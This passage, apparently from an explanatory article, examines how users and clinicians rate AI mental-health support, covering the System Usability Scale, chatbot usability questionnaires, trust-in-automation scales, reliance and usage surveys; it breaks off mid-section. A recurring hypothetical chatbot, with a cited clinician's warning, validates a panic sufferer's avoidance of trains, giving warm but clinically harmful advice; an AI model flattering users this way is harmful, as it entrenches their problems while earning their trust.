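# How users and clinicians rate AI mental-health support: usability, authenticity, trust and reliance

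## What is rated, and by whom?

AI mental-health support is software that does part of the work of helping a person in distress. Most current systems run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce fluent replies. OpenAI built ChatGPT, the best-known example, as a general assistant, but many people talk to it about their troubles. Other systems are used within a treatment programme or to train counsellors. Much of the evidence on how people receive this software consists of ratings, in which users, patients or clinicians mark how far they agree with each of a set of statements about a system.

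### Three situations

Someone lying awake after a quarrel might type the whole story into ChatGPT. Clinicians describe clients like this in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*. One said that for students with no trusted adult around them, ChatGPT becomes "kind of the last resort". Another pointed out that the phone is there at hours when no clinician is. Users rate the chatbot on, for instance, how easy it was to talk to and whether its replies felt sincere. Researchers sometimes also give the transcripts to clinicians, who rate the same replies for quality and safety. Clinicians know more about good practice but less about how the conversation felt to the user, so the two ratings can differ without either being wrong.

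Cognitive behavioural therapy is a structured treatment in which people practise noticing and testing the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. For homework in an online course, a patient might write down a situation that upset her, what she thought at the time, and the evidence for and against that thought. The next day she receives written comments, which may come from a therapist, a language model, or a therapist who edited a model's draft. She rates the comments, typically for helpfulness and for whether they sound as if somebody had read what she wrote. Her ratings may depend on the source label, which is what the programme tells her about who wrote the comments, whether or not it is true. A therapist who checks the drafts can rate them too, and will care about other things, such as errors and how long they take to fix.

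Trainee counsellors rate automated feedback on their own work. A trainee records a practice session and uploads it to software that transcribes the recording, counts things like open questions and reflections (remarks that restate what the client has just said), and returns a score with some suggestions. Other tools propose replies during the session. The trainee rates the feedback for accuracy and usefulness. Unlike a chatbot user, she is rating software that has just graded her work, which gives her a motive to call it accurate if her score was high and inaccurate if it was low. The client may never see the feedback, let alone rate it.

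### How the terms come apart

Suppose a man who has had panic attacks on trains tells a chatbot about them. The app opens at once and the replies are warm, but it advises him to stay off trains until he feels ready. He is delighted, and doesn't know that the advice is bad. Avoiding a feared situation brings immediate relief but tends to keep the fear going, which is why therapists who treat panic help people return to it gradually.

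Usability is how easily people can use a system for its purpose. The international standard divides it into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, but studies of mental-health software mostly rely on users' own ratings, often collected with the System Usability Scale (SUS), ten statements that yield one score from 0 to 100. The man in our example would rate the chatbot's usability highly because getting the advice took no effort. He would also rate it highly on perceived authenticity, which is how genuine or sincere a reader judges a message to be. That rating would accurately record how the message struck him, but it would not establish that the message was sincere.

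Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them when they are uncertain or vulnerable. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. The man trusts the chatbot highly, but its trustworthiness is low, at least on panic. He can report his trust by ticking a box, but to assess the chatbot's trustworthiness, somebody has to check its advice against what clinicians know or track how people who took it fared.

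Trust ratings can depend heavily on who is answering. In a poll by KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, 62% of adults who had used AI for mental-health advice in the past year trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable mental-health information, compared with 16% of those who had not. Both groups were judging much the same products, so the gap is hard to attribute to the products themselves. People who trust AI may be more likely to try it, or trying it may build trust, and a single poll can't separate the two. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 36% of the general public thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, while 17% thought they do more to help. These are opinions about other people's experiences and should be considered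 separately from users' ratings of their own.

Reliance is what people do with the output. If the man stops taking the train, he has relied on the chatbot, and because the advice was wrong, this is over-reliance. If the advice had been sound and he had ignored it, that would be under-reliance. In everyday use, the word has a looser meaning. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* is a survey about an AI well-being app that had stopped being available in the United Kingdom. It includes a question on which single source of support people had relied on most since then. The answers are self-reports rather than a log of what people did.

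Emotional dependence means needing a system for comfort to the point of harm, and it can occur even when the user follows none of the system's advice. For example, a woman might be unable to sleep without an hour of chatbot conversation but ignore every suggestion in it. Fondness or heavy use doesn't amount to dependence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

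Working alliance, a concept from research on human therapy, is the bond between client and helper together with their agreement on goals and on the tasks for reaching them. Researchers measure it by questionnaire and also use it for chatbots. The man on the platform likes the chatbot, and it goes along with his wish to stay off trains, so he sees full agreement about what to do. He could score high on every part of the measure even though avoiding trains is the wrong task.

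In Goichman-Magril's *Is AI making your crisis worse?* (2026), a clinical psychologist warns that chatbots can validate users too readily and that repeated reassurance may reinforce unhealthy patterns. *The Relational Amplifier*, a survey of 584 adults, measured how human-like people found AI and how anxious they felt about it, using a scale adapted from a questionnaire on close relationships. Seeing AI as more human-like was associated with less anxiety about it among people with little distress, but with more anxiety among highly distressed people. People who combined high distress, a human-like view of AI and high anxiety about it were the most likely to use it for support. The survey can't show that a human-like design causes the anxiety, but its results make it risky to treat frequent use as a sign that users feel secure.

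### The statistics

Most ratings come from Likert scales, on which people mark how much they agree with a statement such as "I felt understood". Researchers number the five or seven options from 1 for "strongly disagree" up to 5 or 7 for "strongly agree". Other questions use similar scales to measure something other than agreement. The Ash survey, for example, had a seven-point scale for how often people used AI for support and a five-point scale for its role in their lives, from main source of support to occasional curiosity.

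The mean is the average answer, and the standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from it. Both matter because users can agree or disagree widely and still produce the same mean. If every user picks 3 out of 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0. If half pick 1 and half pick 5, the mean is still 3, but the standard deviation is 2.

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations. If one chatbot averages 3.6 for "I felt understood" and another averages 4.05, and the standard deviation is 0.9 for both, then d = (4.05 − 3.6) / 0.9 = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. This d compares how understood users felt, so it can't be read as a difference in recovery from depression.

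Cronbach's alpha applies to questionnaires with several items, and it shows how far the answers move together. With k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score),

where variance is the standard deviation squared. Values usually fall between 0 and 1, and researchers tend to accept 0.7 or more. A high alpha is weaker praise than it sounds: ten near-copies of the same statement will produce one, whether or not they capture what the questionnaire's title promises.

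A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that accounts for chance variation in sampling. If researchers repeated a survey many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true figure. Pollsters usually report half the interval's width as the margin of error. KFF's margin is 3 percentage points for its full sample of 1,343 people but 8 points for the 234 who had used AI for mental health, so the share of these users who trust it, estimated at 62%, could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 70%. The interval does not account for errors caused by badly worded questions or by surveying the wrong people.

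### How many people use it

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* (Hadar Shoval, Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, found that 29.3% of 584 adults had turned to generative AI for emotional support or coping advice. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%. The medical news site Healio reported these figures in November 2026 in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026).

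NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* ("Every third user turns to AI for psychological help", 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a study that recruited Israelis aged 18 to 70 through an online panel in November 2025. Participants had to have used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar tool for at least one conversation in the past year, so the headline's "every third" is a share of AI users, not of all Israelis. The study did not assess whether the conversations helped or harmed anyone.

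Hadar Shoval and colleagues found that distress was the main predictor of seeking support from AI. People who tend to avoid closeness in relationships were less likely to seek it, even after the researchers adjusted for distress. Ratings from a survey of chatbot users are therefore likely to over-represent people who are struggling and to miss many of those who would dislike the idea of using AI for support.

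The numbers are lower among adults in general. KFF polled Americans between February 24 and March 2, 2026, and found that 16% had used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29, 30% among uninsured people and 14% among the insured. A survey one week earlier, reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), found that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew's accompanying breakdown, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows that the share fell with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over.

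Wording probably explains much of the gap between 16% and 10%. KFF's figure includes people who looked up symptoms or compared treatments. Only 9% of adults told KFF that they had talked through personal concerns with AI as they would with a companion, which is close to Pew's 10%. Researchers' definitions are no narrower. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* counts any resource, intervention or service that promotes or maintains psychological well-being as such support, which would include a page about symptoms.

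Estimates for young people vary more widely. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* found that 13.1% of surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice. About a year later, a new study of the same age group found a rate of 19.2%, as HealthDay reported in *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026). In England, only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students used chatbots for mental-health support, according to Dolan (2026) in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*. Age accounts for part of the difference between the countries. In the earlier American survey, the rate was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, which implies a rate of roughly 8% among those aged 12 to 17, still about three times the English figure.

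*Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, cites much higher figures of 24% of adults in the United States and 37% in the United Kingdom, but acknowledges that robust epidemiological data are not yet available. For American adults, KFF's 16% is the safer figure because it comes from a nationally representative sample and covers a stated period.

### Why anyone collects these ratings

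Ratings are cheap and quick to collect. A user can answer ten statements in a couple of minutes at the end of a chat, whereas a trial that measures symptoms needs a comparison group and usually months of follow-up. A developer can use ratings to compare two versions of an app within a week. A clinic can use them to find out whether patients and staff would tolerate a system before paying for it, and a research team can use them to screen out a confusing prototype before trying it on patients in a trial.

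Clinicians also do not see much of this use. HealthDay reported that 63% of the young Americans who used chatbots for mental-health advice had told nobody. In KFF's poll, 42% of adults who had used AI for their mental health followed up with a mental-health professional. For the rest, there may be no clinical record, so asking them is often the only practical way to learn about their use.

The remaining reason is that people will not use a system they distrust, so it can't help them. In *Trust and Anxious Attachment Predict Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counselling*, Wu, Liew and Dorahy (2025) surveyed 239 American adults who had never used conversational AI for mental-health support (a detail from Inside Government's *Attachment styles shape adoption of AI counselling tools*). Those who trusted it more were more willing to take up AI counselling, which is a good reason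 for a developer to ask about trust before a launch. However, the survey recorded willingness at a single moment, among people who had not yet tried it, so it doesn't show how many of the willing would have gone on to use it.

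## What does a System Usability Scale score mean?

John Brooke wrote the System Usability Scale in the mid-1980s at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, while trying to make office software easier to use. Customers visited his laboratory in Reading, England, for sessions of about half an hour and spent most of that time doing tasks while he watched, so any questionnaire had to be short. He shared the scale freely in 1986 and published it in a book chapter in 1996.

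*SUS* (2013), a retrospective by Brooke, describes how he chose the scale's items. Twenty colleagues, from secretaries to systems programmers, used 50 candidate statements to rate two programs, one generally agreed to be really easy to use and the other almost impossible. Brooke kept the ten statements whose answers were most strongly correlated with each other (0.7 to 0.9 in absolute value, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The ten are therefore good at distinguishing an easy program from a very difficult one. He did not choose them to cover everything that makes software good, or the particular qualities needed in software that gives advice about panic attacks.

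The 1996 chapter reported no test of reliability or validity, according to HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires. Other researchers have since supplied much of the missing evidence. In *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean*, Bangor, Kortum and Miller (2009) cite their earlier analysis of 2,324 completed questionnaires, which found a high Cronbach's alpha of 0.91.

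### From ten answers to one score

Users answer on a five-point Likert scale. The odd-numbered statements praise the system and the even-numbered ones criticise it. In substance, they are:

| Item | Statement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I would like to use it frequently | answer − 1 |
| 2 | It was unnecessarily complex | 5 − answer |
| 3 | It was easy to use | answer − 1 |
| 4 | I would need a technical person's help to use it | 5 − answer |
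| 5 | Its functions were well integrated | answer − 1 |
| 6 | It was too inconsistent | 5 − answer |
| 7 | Most people would learn it very quickly | answer − 1 |
| 8 | It was very cumbersome | 5 − answer |
| 9 | I felt very confident using it | answer − 1 |
| 10 | I had to learn a lot before I could get going | 5 − answer |

Each item yields between 0 and 4 points, and more points always mean a better opinion. The points add up to at most 40, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches the range to 100. Collecting the terms gives a shorter formula:

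SUS = 2.5 × (20 + sum of odd answers − sum of even answers).

Suppose a user marks 4 on every odd item and 2 on every even item, meaning she agrees with all the positive statements and disagrees with all the negative ones, but never strongly. Her odd answers add up to 20 and her even answers to 10, so her score is 2.5 × (20 + 20 − 10) = 75.

A second user marks 3 for every item, perhaps because he has no opinion. Both of his sums are 15, so they cancel and he scores 2.5 × 20 = 50. A third user marks 4 for every item. She has agreed both that the system is easy to use and that it is cumbersome, which suggests that she wasn't reading closely or tends to agree with any statement. Her sums also cancel, so she scores 50 too, and someone who sees only the totals can't tell the two users apart.

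Brooke alternated positive and negative statements to make people think about each one. But some users don't notice the switch, and some researchers forget to reverse-score the even items. If a researcher scored the first user's sheet by subtracting 1 from every answer, her score would drop from 75 to 50. The usability researchers Jeff Sauro and James Lewis wrote an all-positive version to avoid such errors, and Brooke concedes that he might do things differently if he were starting again.

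The multiplication by 2.5 has no scientific purpose. Brooke calls it a marketing strategy, because busy managers at the company would grasp a scale from 0 to 100 faster than one from 10 to 50. The 0 to 100 scale also makes it easy to misread the score as a percentage. A score of 75 doesn't mean that 75% of users were satisfied, or that users completed 75% of their tasks.

### What counts as a good score

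To match SUS scores with verbal labels, Bangor and colleagues added an eleventh question, which asked 964 people to rate a product's user-friendliness on seven options from "worst imaginable" to "best imaginable". These ratings correlated with SUS scores at 0.82. People who chose "OK" gave an average SUS score of 50.9. MeasuringU, a usability research company, puts "good" at about 71 and "excellent" above 85 in its summary of the same data. Some project teams took "OK" to mean that a product needed no more work, although scores in that range were clearly poor.

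Percentiles compare a product's score with those of other products. In MeasuringU's data on hundreds of products, the average score is 68, and a score of 75 is higher than 73% of scores. Lewis and Sauro converted these ranks into school grades, with 75 earning a B.

A product gets a B and is rated "good" if its users only mildly approve of it on every item. The ranking is also sensitive to small changes because product averages are close together. Fewer than 5% of the 273 studies in Bangor and colleagues' collection averaged below 50. One step on one item is worth 2.5 points. If every user of an average product moved three answers one step in its favour, its score would rise from 68 to 75.5, and it would overtake nearly a quarter of the database.

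Two systems are used to convert System Usability Scale scores to letter grades. Bangor and colleagues proposed ordinary school marks, with 80 to 89 as a B and 90 or more as an A. Lewis and Sauro grade on a curve, so a score of 82 is an A on their scale but a B on Bangor's.

These benchmarks come mostly from ordinary commercial products. Bangor and colleagues tested websites, mobile phones, telephone voice menus and television interfaces, and participants filled in the SUS after doing a set of representative tasks. People usually know whether they managed to book a ticket on a website. Even so, the researchers noticed participants giving favourable scores after failing the tasks, and Brooke reports only a modest correlation between SUS scores and performance. A person who asks a chatbot what to do about panic attacks on trains may not find out for months whether the answer was any good, so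 the link between score and success is unlikely to be stronger for mental-health chatbots.

Chatbots also have unusually simple interfaces. Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues (2019, *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot*) tested a chatbot called WeightMentor and found that users reached their best performance on its tasks after one repetition. Its usability scores were generally high. They attributed such scores to the simple interface and conversational format, and warned that conventional usability methods may be less accurate for chatbots. A chatbot may therefore score above the general average of 68 partly because it has a text box instead of menus.

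Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022) concluded in *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps* that the general benchmark of 68 is also suitable for health apps. The 117 published scores they gathered averaged 76.6, but more than half were for physical-activity apps, which averaged 83.3. Nearly all of those scores came from one paper about the most popular apps. Without the physical-activity apps, the average was 68.05.

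That conclusion is reasonable for health apps as a whole, but it gives little guidance on mental health. Apps for depression and suicide prevention shared a category with apps for obesity, allergies and quitting smoking, and the category's 25 scores averaged 71.3. The typical score came from about six users, and researchers may have been keener to publish good results than bad ones. The papers date from 2014 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

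*Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia* (2026), a pilot study with survivors of sexual assault in South Africa, cites a higher average of 81.0 for the ten most popular phone apps. Whether a chatbot that scores 75 is above average therefore depends on the comparison. It is above average for products in general, slightly below average for the full set of health apps and well below the average for the most popular phone apps.

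### Items that fit mental-health support badly

The first item gives points for wanting to use the system frequently, which makes sense for an email program. The woman in the earlier example, who can't sleep without an hour of chatbot conversation, would mark 5. A man who has finished an online course for panic and no longer needs it might mark 2, even though the course did what he wanted. Her answer would add 7.5 more points to the system's score than his.

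Researchers can leave out the item about wanting to use the system often and multiply the remaining points by 100/36 instead of 2.5. In a pool of 9,156 questionnaires from industrial studies, dropping any single item changed the average score by less than one point, because people who liked those products generally also wanted to use them often. That may not hold for a chatbot for people in distress, whose wish to use it may have more to do with loneliness than with the software.

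Item 9, on confidence, is easy to misread. The man whose chatbot told him to stay off trains could feel very confident using it, in the sense that he knew what to type and never got lost. He might also have been confident in its advice, but the item doesn't separate the two. If a paper reports that users "felt confident" based on item 9, the finding is about operating the chatbot.

Any chat window can easily score well on three other items. Anyone who can send a text message will probably disagree that they would need a technical person's help (item 4) or had to learn a lot first (item 10), and will agree that most people would learn to use it quickly (item 7). Together these items are worth up to 30 of the 100 points, and a chatbot can get most of them without saying anything useful about the user's problem.

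No item on the scale covers accuracy, safety or privacy. A chatbot could give dangerous advice and pass the conversation to advertisers without lowering its score, provided that its users didn't notice. Brooke recounts Sauro's finding that people who had seen a system for only five or six seconds gave it scores very similar to those of people who had used it for an extended period. (Scores after about ten minutes were different, and nobody has explained why.) People can't judge a chatbot's advice in five or six seconds, so it is doubtful that the score would pick up such faults indirectly.

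Brooke answers complaints about individual SUS items by arguing that only the sum of all ten is meant to be informative. He says the items were chosen because they drew the most extreme answers about extreme systems. This is a good defence of the SUS as a measure of perceived usability, and a reason not to rewrite items casually, but it doesn't support using the sum to measure more than usability. A trainee counsellor may find it effortless to upload a session and read the results, and give the software a score of 90, even though it miscounts her reflections.

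Users may also interpret "the system" differently. A patient in an online course might think of the website, the exercises or the comments on her homework. *Co-Created Digital Pretherapy Psychoeducation for Outpatients in Specialized Mental Health Care* (2026) handled this by giving patients the SUS twice, first about the patient portal, including login and navigation, and then about the videos and tasks inside it. If researchers give the SUS once and ask only about "the system", a low score could reflect a forgotten password or a confusing comment.

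### Questionnaires for therapies and chatbots

The Intervention Usability Scale adapts the SUS to rate treatments instead of software. In *Assessing the usability of complex psychosocial interventions*, Lyon, Pullmann and colleagues (2021) replaced "system" with "intervention" in the SUS and tried the scale on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. In principle, a therapist whose treatment programme includes AI feedback could use the scale to rate the whole programme from the perspective of someone delivering it.

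It is unclear what the adapted scale measures. Mikkonen, Hannukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Construct validity, reliability and measurement invariance of the intervention usability scale*, gave a Finnish version to 921 professionals who had trained, or were training, in guided self-help and to 455 in a longer programme of face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy. They used factor analysis, which sorts items into groups whose answers are correlated. A questionnaire that measures one thing should produce one group. Lyon and colleagues had found two, which they called "usable" and "learnable". The Finnish data on guided self-help produced three, which fitted the data on face-to-face therapy poorly.

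All five positive statements fell into one group, and the five negative statements filled the other two. Mikkonen and colleagues think this mainly reflects how people respond to negative wording rather than usability. They also doubt that the concept of usability carries over from software to therapy at all, since it is unclear what goal a therapist should reach efficiently when she "uses" a months-long treatment. They advise against using the scale for psychological treatments until it has been validated further. The Finnish translation may have contributed to the result, but it can't easily explain why the same translation produced different results for two therapies.

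The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire also covers software usability, but adds questions about conversation. According to the guide to Ulster University's *Chatbot Usability Questionnaire*, it has 16 items, eight positive and eight negative, and a score out of 100. *Democratizing the Development of Chatbots to Improve Public Health*, a study of a chatbot about COVID-19 misinformation, lists items on whether the chatbot had a realistic and engaging personality, seemed too robotic, explained its scope and purpose, understood the user and coped with errors. The item on scope is especially useful for mental health, because users should know that a chatbot is not a crisis service. The item closest to measuring accuracy asks whether the responses were useful, appropriate and informative, and the man who stayed off trains would have marked it 5.

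Ulster University acknowledges that the original validation involved only 26 people. The questionnaire also lacks a well-established average, so researchers have borrowed one from the SUS. *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot* (2026), a study of a chatbot for better sleep, compares a score of 85.2 with the SUS benchmark of 68. Both questionnaires run from 0 to 100, but that doesn't make their scores comparable. Whether 85.2 is high for a chatbot on this questionnaire depends on what other chatbots score on it.

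For *The Chatbot Usability Scale*, Borsci, Malizia and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature, surveyed experts and novices, held focus groups and had people test chatbots, with 141 participants overall. The resulting scale has 15 items in five groups, which cover, among other things, how accessible the chatbot is, how well its functions work and how efficiently it converses. Reliability estimates ranged from 0.76 to 0.87. In a student thesis, *The chatbot usability scale*, Huijsmans (2022) tested an 11-item version from a later factor analysis.

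Unlike the SUS, Borsci's scale has an item on privacy, although users can report only whether the conversation feels private because they can't check how the company handles their data. The 15-item version also correlates strongly with a very short general usability questionnaire. This is evidence that it measures usability, but it also suggests that much of the total score reflects a general impression that a shorter form would capture. The scale's advantage probably comes from its separate groups of items, which can show a developer that a chatbot is easy to find but slow to get to the point.

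For a study of AI mental-health support, either chatbot questionnaire describes the conversation better than the SUS, but far more SUS data is available for comparison.

### When nearly everyone gives top marks

*Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care* (Russ, Mross and colleagues, 2025) reports SUS scores from 20 patients at a German hospital who had non-urgent complaints, mostly injuries. The patients sat in a cabin where sensors took their vital signs and an on-screen avatar asked about their symptoms. A language model then suggested a diagnosis and wrote a report for the staff. The average SUS score was 90.6, with a standard deviation of 7.9. No patient gave a score below 68, but the scale's internal consistency was low (Cronbach's alpha was 0.44).

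Russ and colleagues explain that answers clustered at the top of the positive items and the bottom of the negative ones, which left little variation. Splitting the variation in two shows why that lowers alpha. One part, c, is shared: people who like the system more give it more points on every item. The other part, q, consists of quirks that affect one item and not the rest. In the terms of the earlier formula, the average item variance is c + q, and the variance of the ten-item total is 100c + 10q. Putting these into the formula gives

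α = 10c / (10c + q).

Alpha is high when the shared part is large compared with the quirks. In the pool of 9,156 industrial questionnaires, scores had a standard deviation of 20.2 and an alpha of 0.91, which gives c = 0.59 and q = 0.59. The same calculation for the German patients gives c = 0.044 and q = 0.56. Their quirks were about as large as those in the industrial pool, but their shared variation was less than a tenth as large.

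Because the scale stops at 5, a patient who found the cabin pleasant and one who found it wonderful will both mark 5 for ease of use, and this ceiling hides the difference between them. Particular items can still get low scores. A patient might love the cabin but mark 2 for wanting to use it frequently, since few people want to be in an emergency department often.

The low alpha is therefore not evidence that the patients answered carelessly or secretly disliked the cabin. But the scores barely distinguish one patient from another, so they could hardly show whether patients who found the system easier to use also trusted it more. An improved version could gain fewer than ten points. With only 20 patients, the alpha of 0.44 is itself a rough estimate.

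All 20 of these patients strongly agreed that the system was easy to use, but only 12 agreed that the information they received was of high quality. On a separate trust questionnaire, they rated the system's reliability and competence at 3.62 out of 5. Russ and colleagues did not test whether the suggested diagnoses were correct.

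## What do trust-in-automation questionnaires measure?

The German emergency patients who found their assessment cabin easy to use were less sure that it was reliable and competent. Researchers record such doubts with trust-in-automation questionnaires, on which people rate statements about a machine's reliability, honesty and safety.

The most widely used trust-in-automation questionnaire comes from research for the US Air Force in the 1990s, when automation mostly meant systems such as autopilots and cruise control. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published it in a journal in 2000. Its twelve statements appear in papers under three names: the Trust in Automation Scale, the Trust between People and Automation scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey.

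### From 138 words to twelve statements

Earlier trust questionnaires were based on their designers' theories of what trust consists of. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, started from how people use words. They collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English which words were related to trust. The students also wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied more words. The researchers removed most of the words the students found irrelevant or ambiguous, leaving 96.

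Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, thinking of other people, automated systems, or trust in general. In a final experiment, 30 more people judged how similar the 30 words with the strongest ratings were to each other, comparing all 435 pairs. Only ten of them did this with automated systems in mind, and the scale is based on their answers.

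The researchers used cluster analysis, which groups items that people judge to be similar, to sort the words into twelve groups, and then wrote a statement for each group. "Sneaky" and "steal" became a statement that the system behaves in an underhanded manner. The group containing "reliability" also included "honesty", "promise", "friendship" and "love", and it became "The system is reliable".

Items 1 to 5 express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded manner, I am suspicious of it, I am wary of it, and its actions will do harm. Items 6 to 12 express trust: I am confident in the system, it provides security, it has integrity, it is dependable, it is reliable, I can trust it, and I am familiar with it. People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

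Participants in the three experiments rated single words, not these twelve statements, and had no particular machine in front of them. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review, criticises the scale because Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. Jian and colleagues themselves called the scale a proposal. They suggested testing it by letting a system get worse and checking whether people's ratings fell along with their use of the system.

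The last item, on familiarity, is a poor test of trust. The seven students had rated "familiarity" and some other words from older questionnaires as unrelated to trust, but the researchers kept these words for continuity with earlier work. The 120 later raters put familiarity among the five words most related to trust in automation. Even if the two are related, someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year and thinks it is deceptive should mark 7 for familiarity, which raises her trust score.

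### One sheet, two totals

Suppose a patient rates the software that comments on her homework. She marks 3 for each of the five distrust items and 5 for each of the seven trust items, so she trusts it mildly. To combine her answers into one trust score, a researcher has to reverse the distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, which turns a 3 into a 5. Her total is then

5 × (8 − 3) + 7 × 5 = 60,

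out of a possible 84. Without the reversal, it is 5 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 50.

Totals run from 12 to 84, because every item contributes at least 1. Marking 4 on every item gives the neutral total, 48. Readers who take half of 84, or 42, as neutral can mistake a neutral score for mild trust. Converting totals to percentages of 84 makes this worse. The patient's 60 becomes 71%, which sounds like a lot of trust, but a neutral total is 57%.

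| Person | Distrust items | Trust items | Total with reversal | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts completely | 1 | 7 | 84 | 54 |
| Trusts mildly | 3 | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Distrusts completely | 7 | 1 | 12 | 42 |
| Marks 7 for everything | 7 | 7 | 54 | 84 |

If researchers don't reverse-score the distrust items, complete trust and complete distrust are only 12 points apart, and the highest score goes to someone who rates the system as both extremely deceptive and extremely high in integrity.

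Jian and colleagues gave no rule for adding up the answers, and researchers score them in two ways. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, report that some reverse the distrust items and average all twelve, while others reverse nothing and report separate averages for distrust and trust. Both methods are workable, but researchers have to state which they used. Without that information, a "trust score of 50" could come from the patient above, if the distrust items weren't reversed, or from someone who is almost exactly neutral. The scoring method therefore matters when interpreting the trust scores that clinicians have given to the emotional-support chatbots Wysa and Replika.

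### Are trust and distrust opposites?

A single total score makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it was, and that researchers didn't need to measure the two separately. In their data, the more closely people related a word to trust in automation, the more strongly they rated it as the opposite of distrust, with a correlation of −0.95.

I think that reads too much into the number, because the correlation is across words rather than people. It shows that "honesty" counts in favour of trust about as much as it counts against distrust. To find out whether one person can both trust and distrust the same chatbot, researchers need people's ratings of actual systems.

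Scharowski and colleagues collected such ratings from 1,485 Americans. Each watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the scale after each. Each participant saw one system work well and the other fail. The working chatbot answered basic questions correctly, for instance that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the failing one answered that 50 is bigger than 5000 and that the sky is brown.

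The scale clearly distinguished the good chatbot from the bad one. The good chatbot averaged 4.57 on the trust items and 2.31 on the distrust items, while the bad one averaged 2.00 and 4.81. But trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70, even though the bad videos both lowered trust and raised distrust, which would have tended to strengthen the correlation.

The researchers also compared two statistical models of the answers, one with a single dimension and one with separate dimensions for trust and distrust. The two-dimension model fit clearly better but met only one of their two targets. It scored 0.952 on the comparative fit index, where they wanted at least 0.95, and the single-dimension model scored 0.887. On a measure of error, where they wanted less than 0.06, the two-dimension model scored 0.103 and the single-dimension model 0.157.

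Scharowski and colleagues give an example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. Similarly, a woman using a chatbot for counselling might trust it to calm her down but distrust everything it says about her medication. If she marks 6 for all twelve items, her total after reverse-scoring the distrust items is 52. A man who has never tried the chatbot and marks 4 throughout gets 48. Their totals are nearly the same, although she has strong opinions in both directions and he has none.

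The two dimensions may simply reflect the wording of the questionnaire, because all the distrust items are negative statements. Some people tend to pick high numbers whatever the statement. This pushes their trust and distrust answers up together, so the two look less like opposites than they are. Mikkonen and colleagues suspected the same problem with negative statements in their usability questionnaire for therapies.

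Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point to their data on emotions. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings and −0.32 with negative feelings, while distrust correlated at −0.17 with positive feelings and 0.46 with negative feelings. They argue that if distrust were just the opposite of trust, the correlations should differ only in sign. This is less decisive than it looks, because high numbers on the emotion questionnaire always meant more of a feeling. A habit of picking high numbers would therefore strengthen the two positive correlations and weaken the two negative ones.

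McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of items and couldn't rule out that the wording caused them. They averaged all twelve items anyway, citing the scale's high internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 in their first study). But alpha can also be high when a questionnaire measures two strongly related things.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate trust and distrust scores, with no answers reversed. This seems right even though it is unsettled whether trust and distrust are separate dimensions. If a paper reports the average distrust answer D and the average trust answer T, readers who want a single score can calculate the total as 40 − 5D + 7T, but they can't recover D and T from the total alone.

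### Order, wording and borrowed items

On the original form, items about whether the system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful come before any positive items. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested the form in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* and found that it skews answers towards positive ratings.

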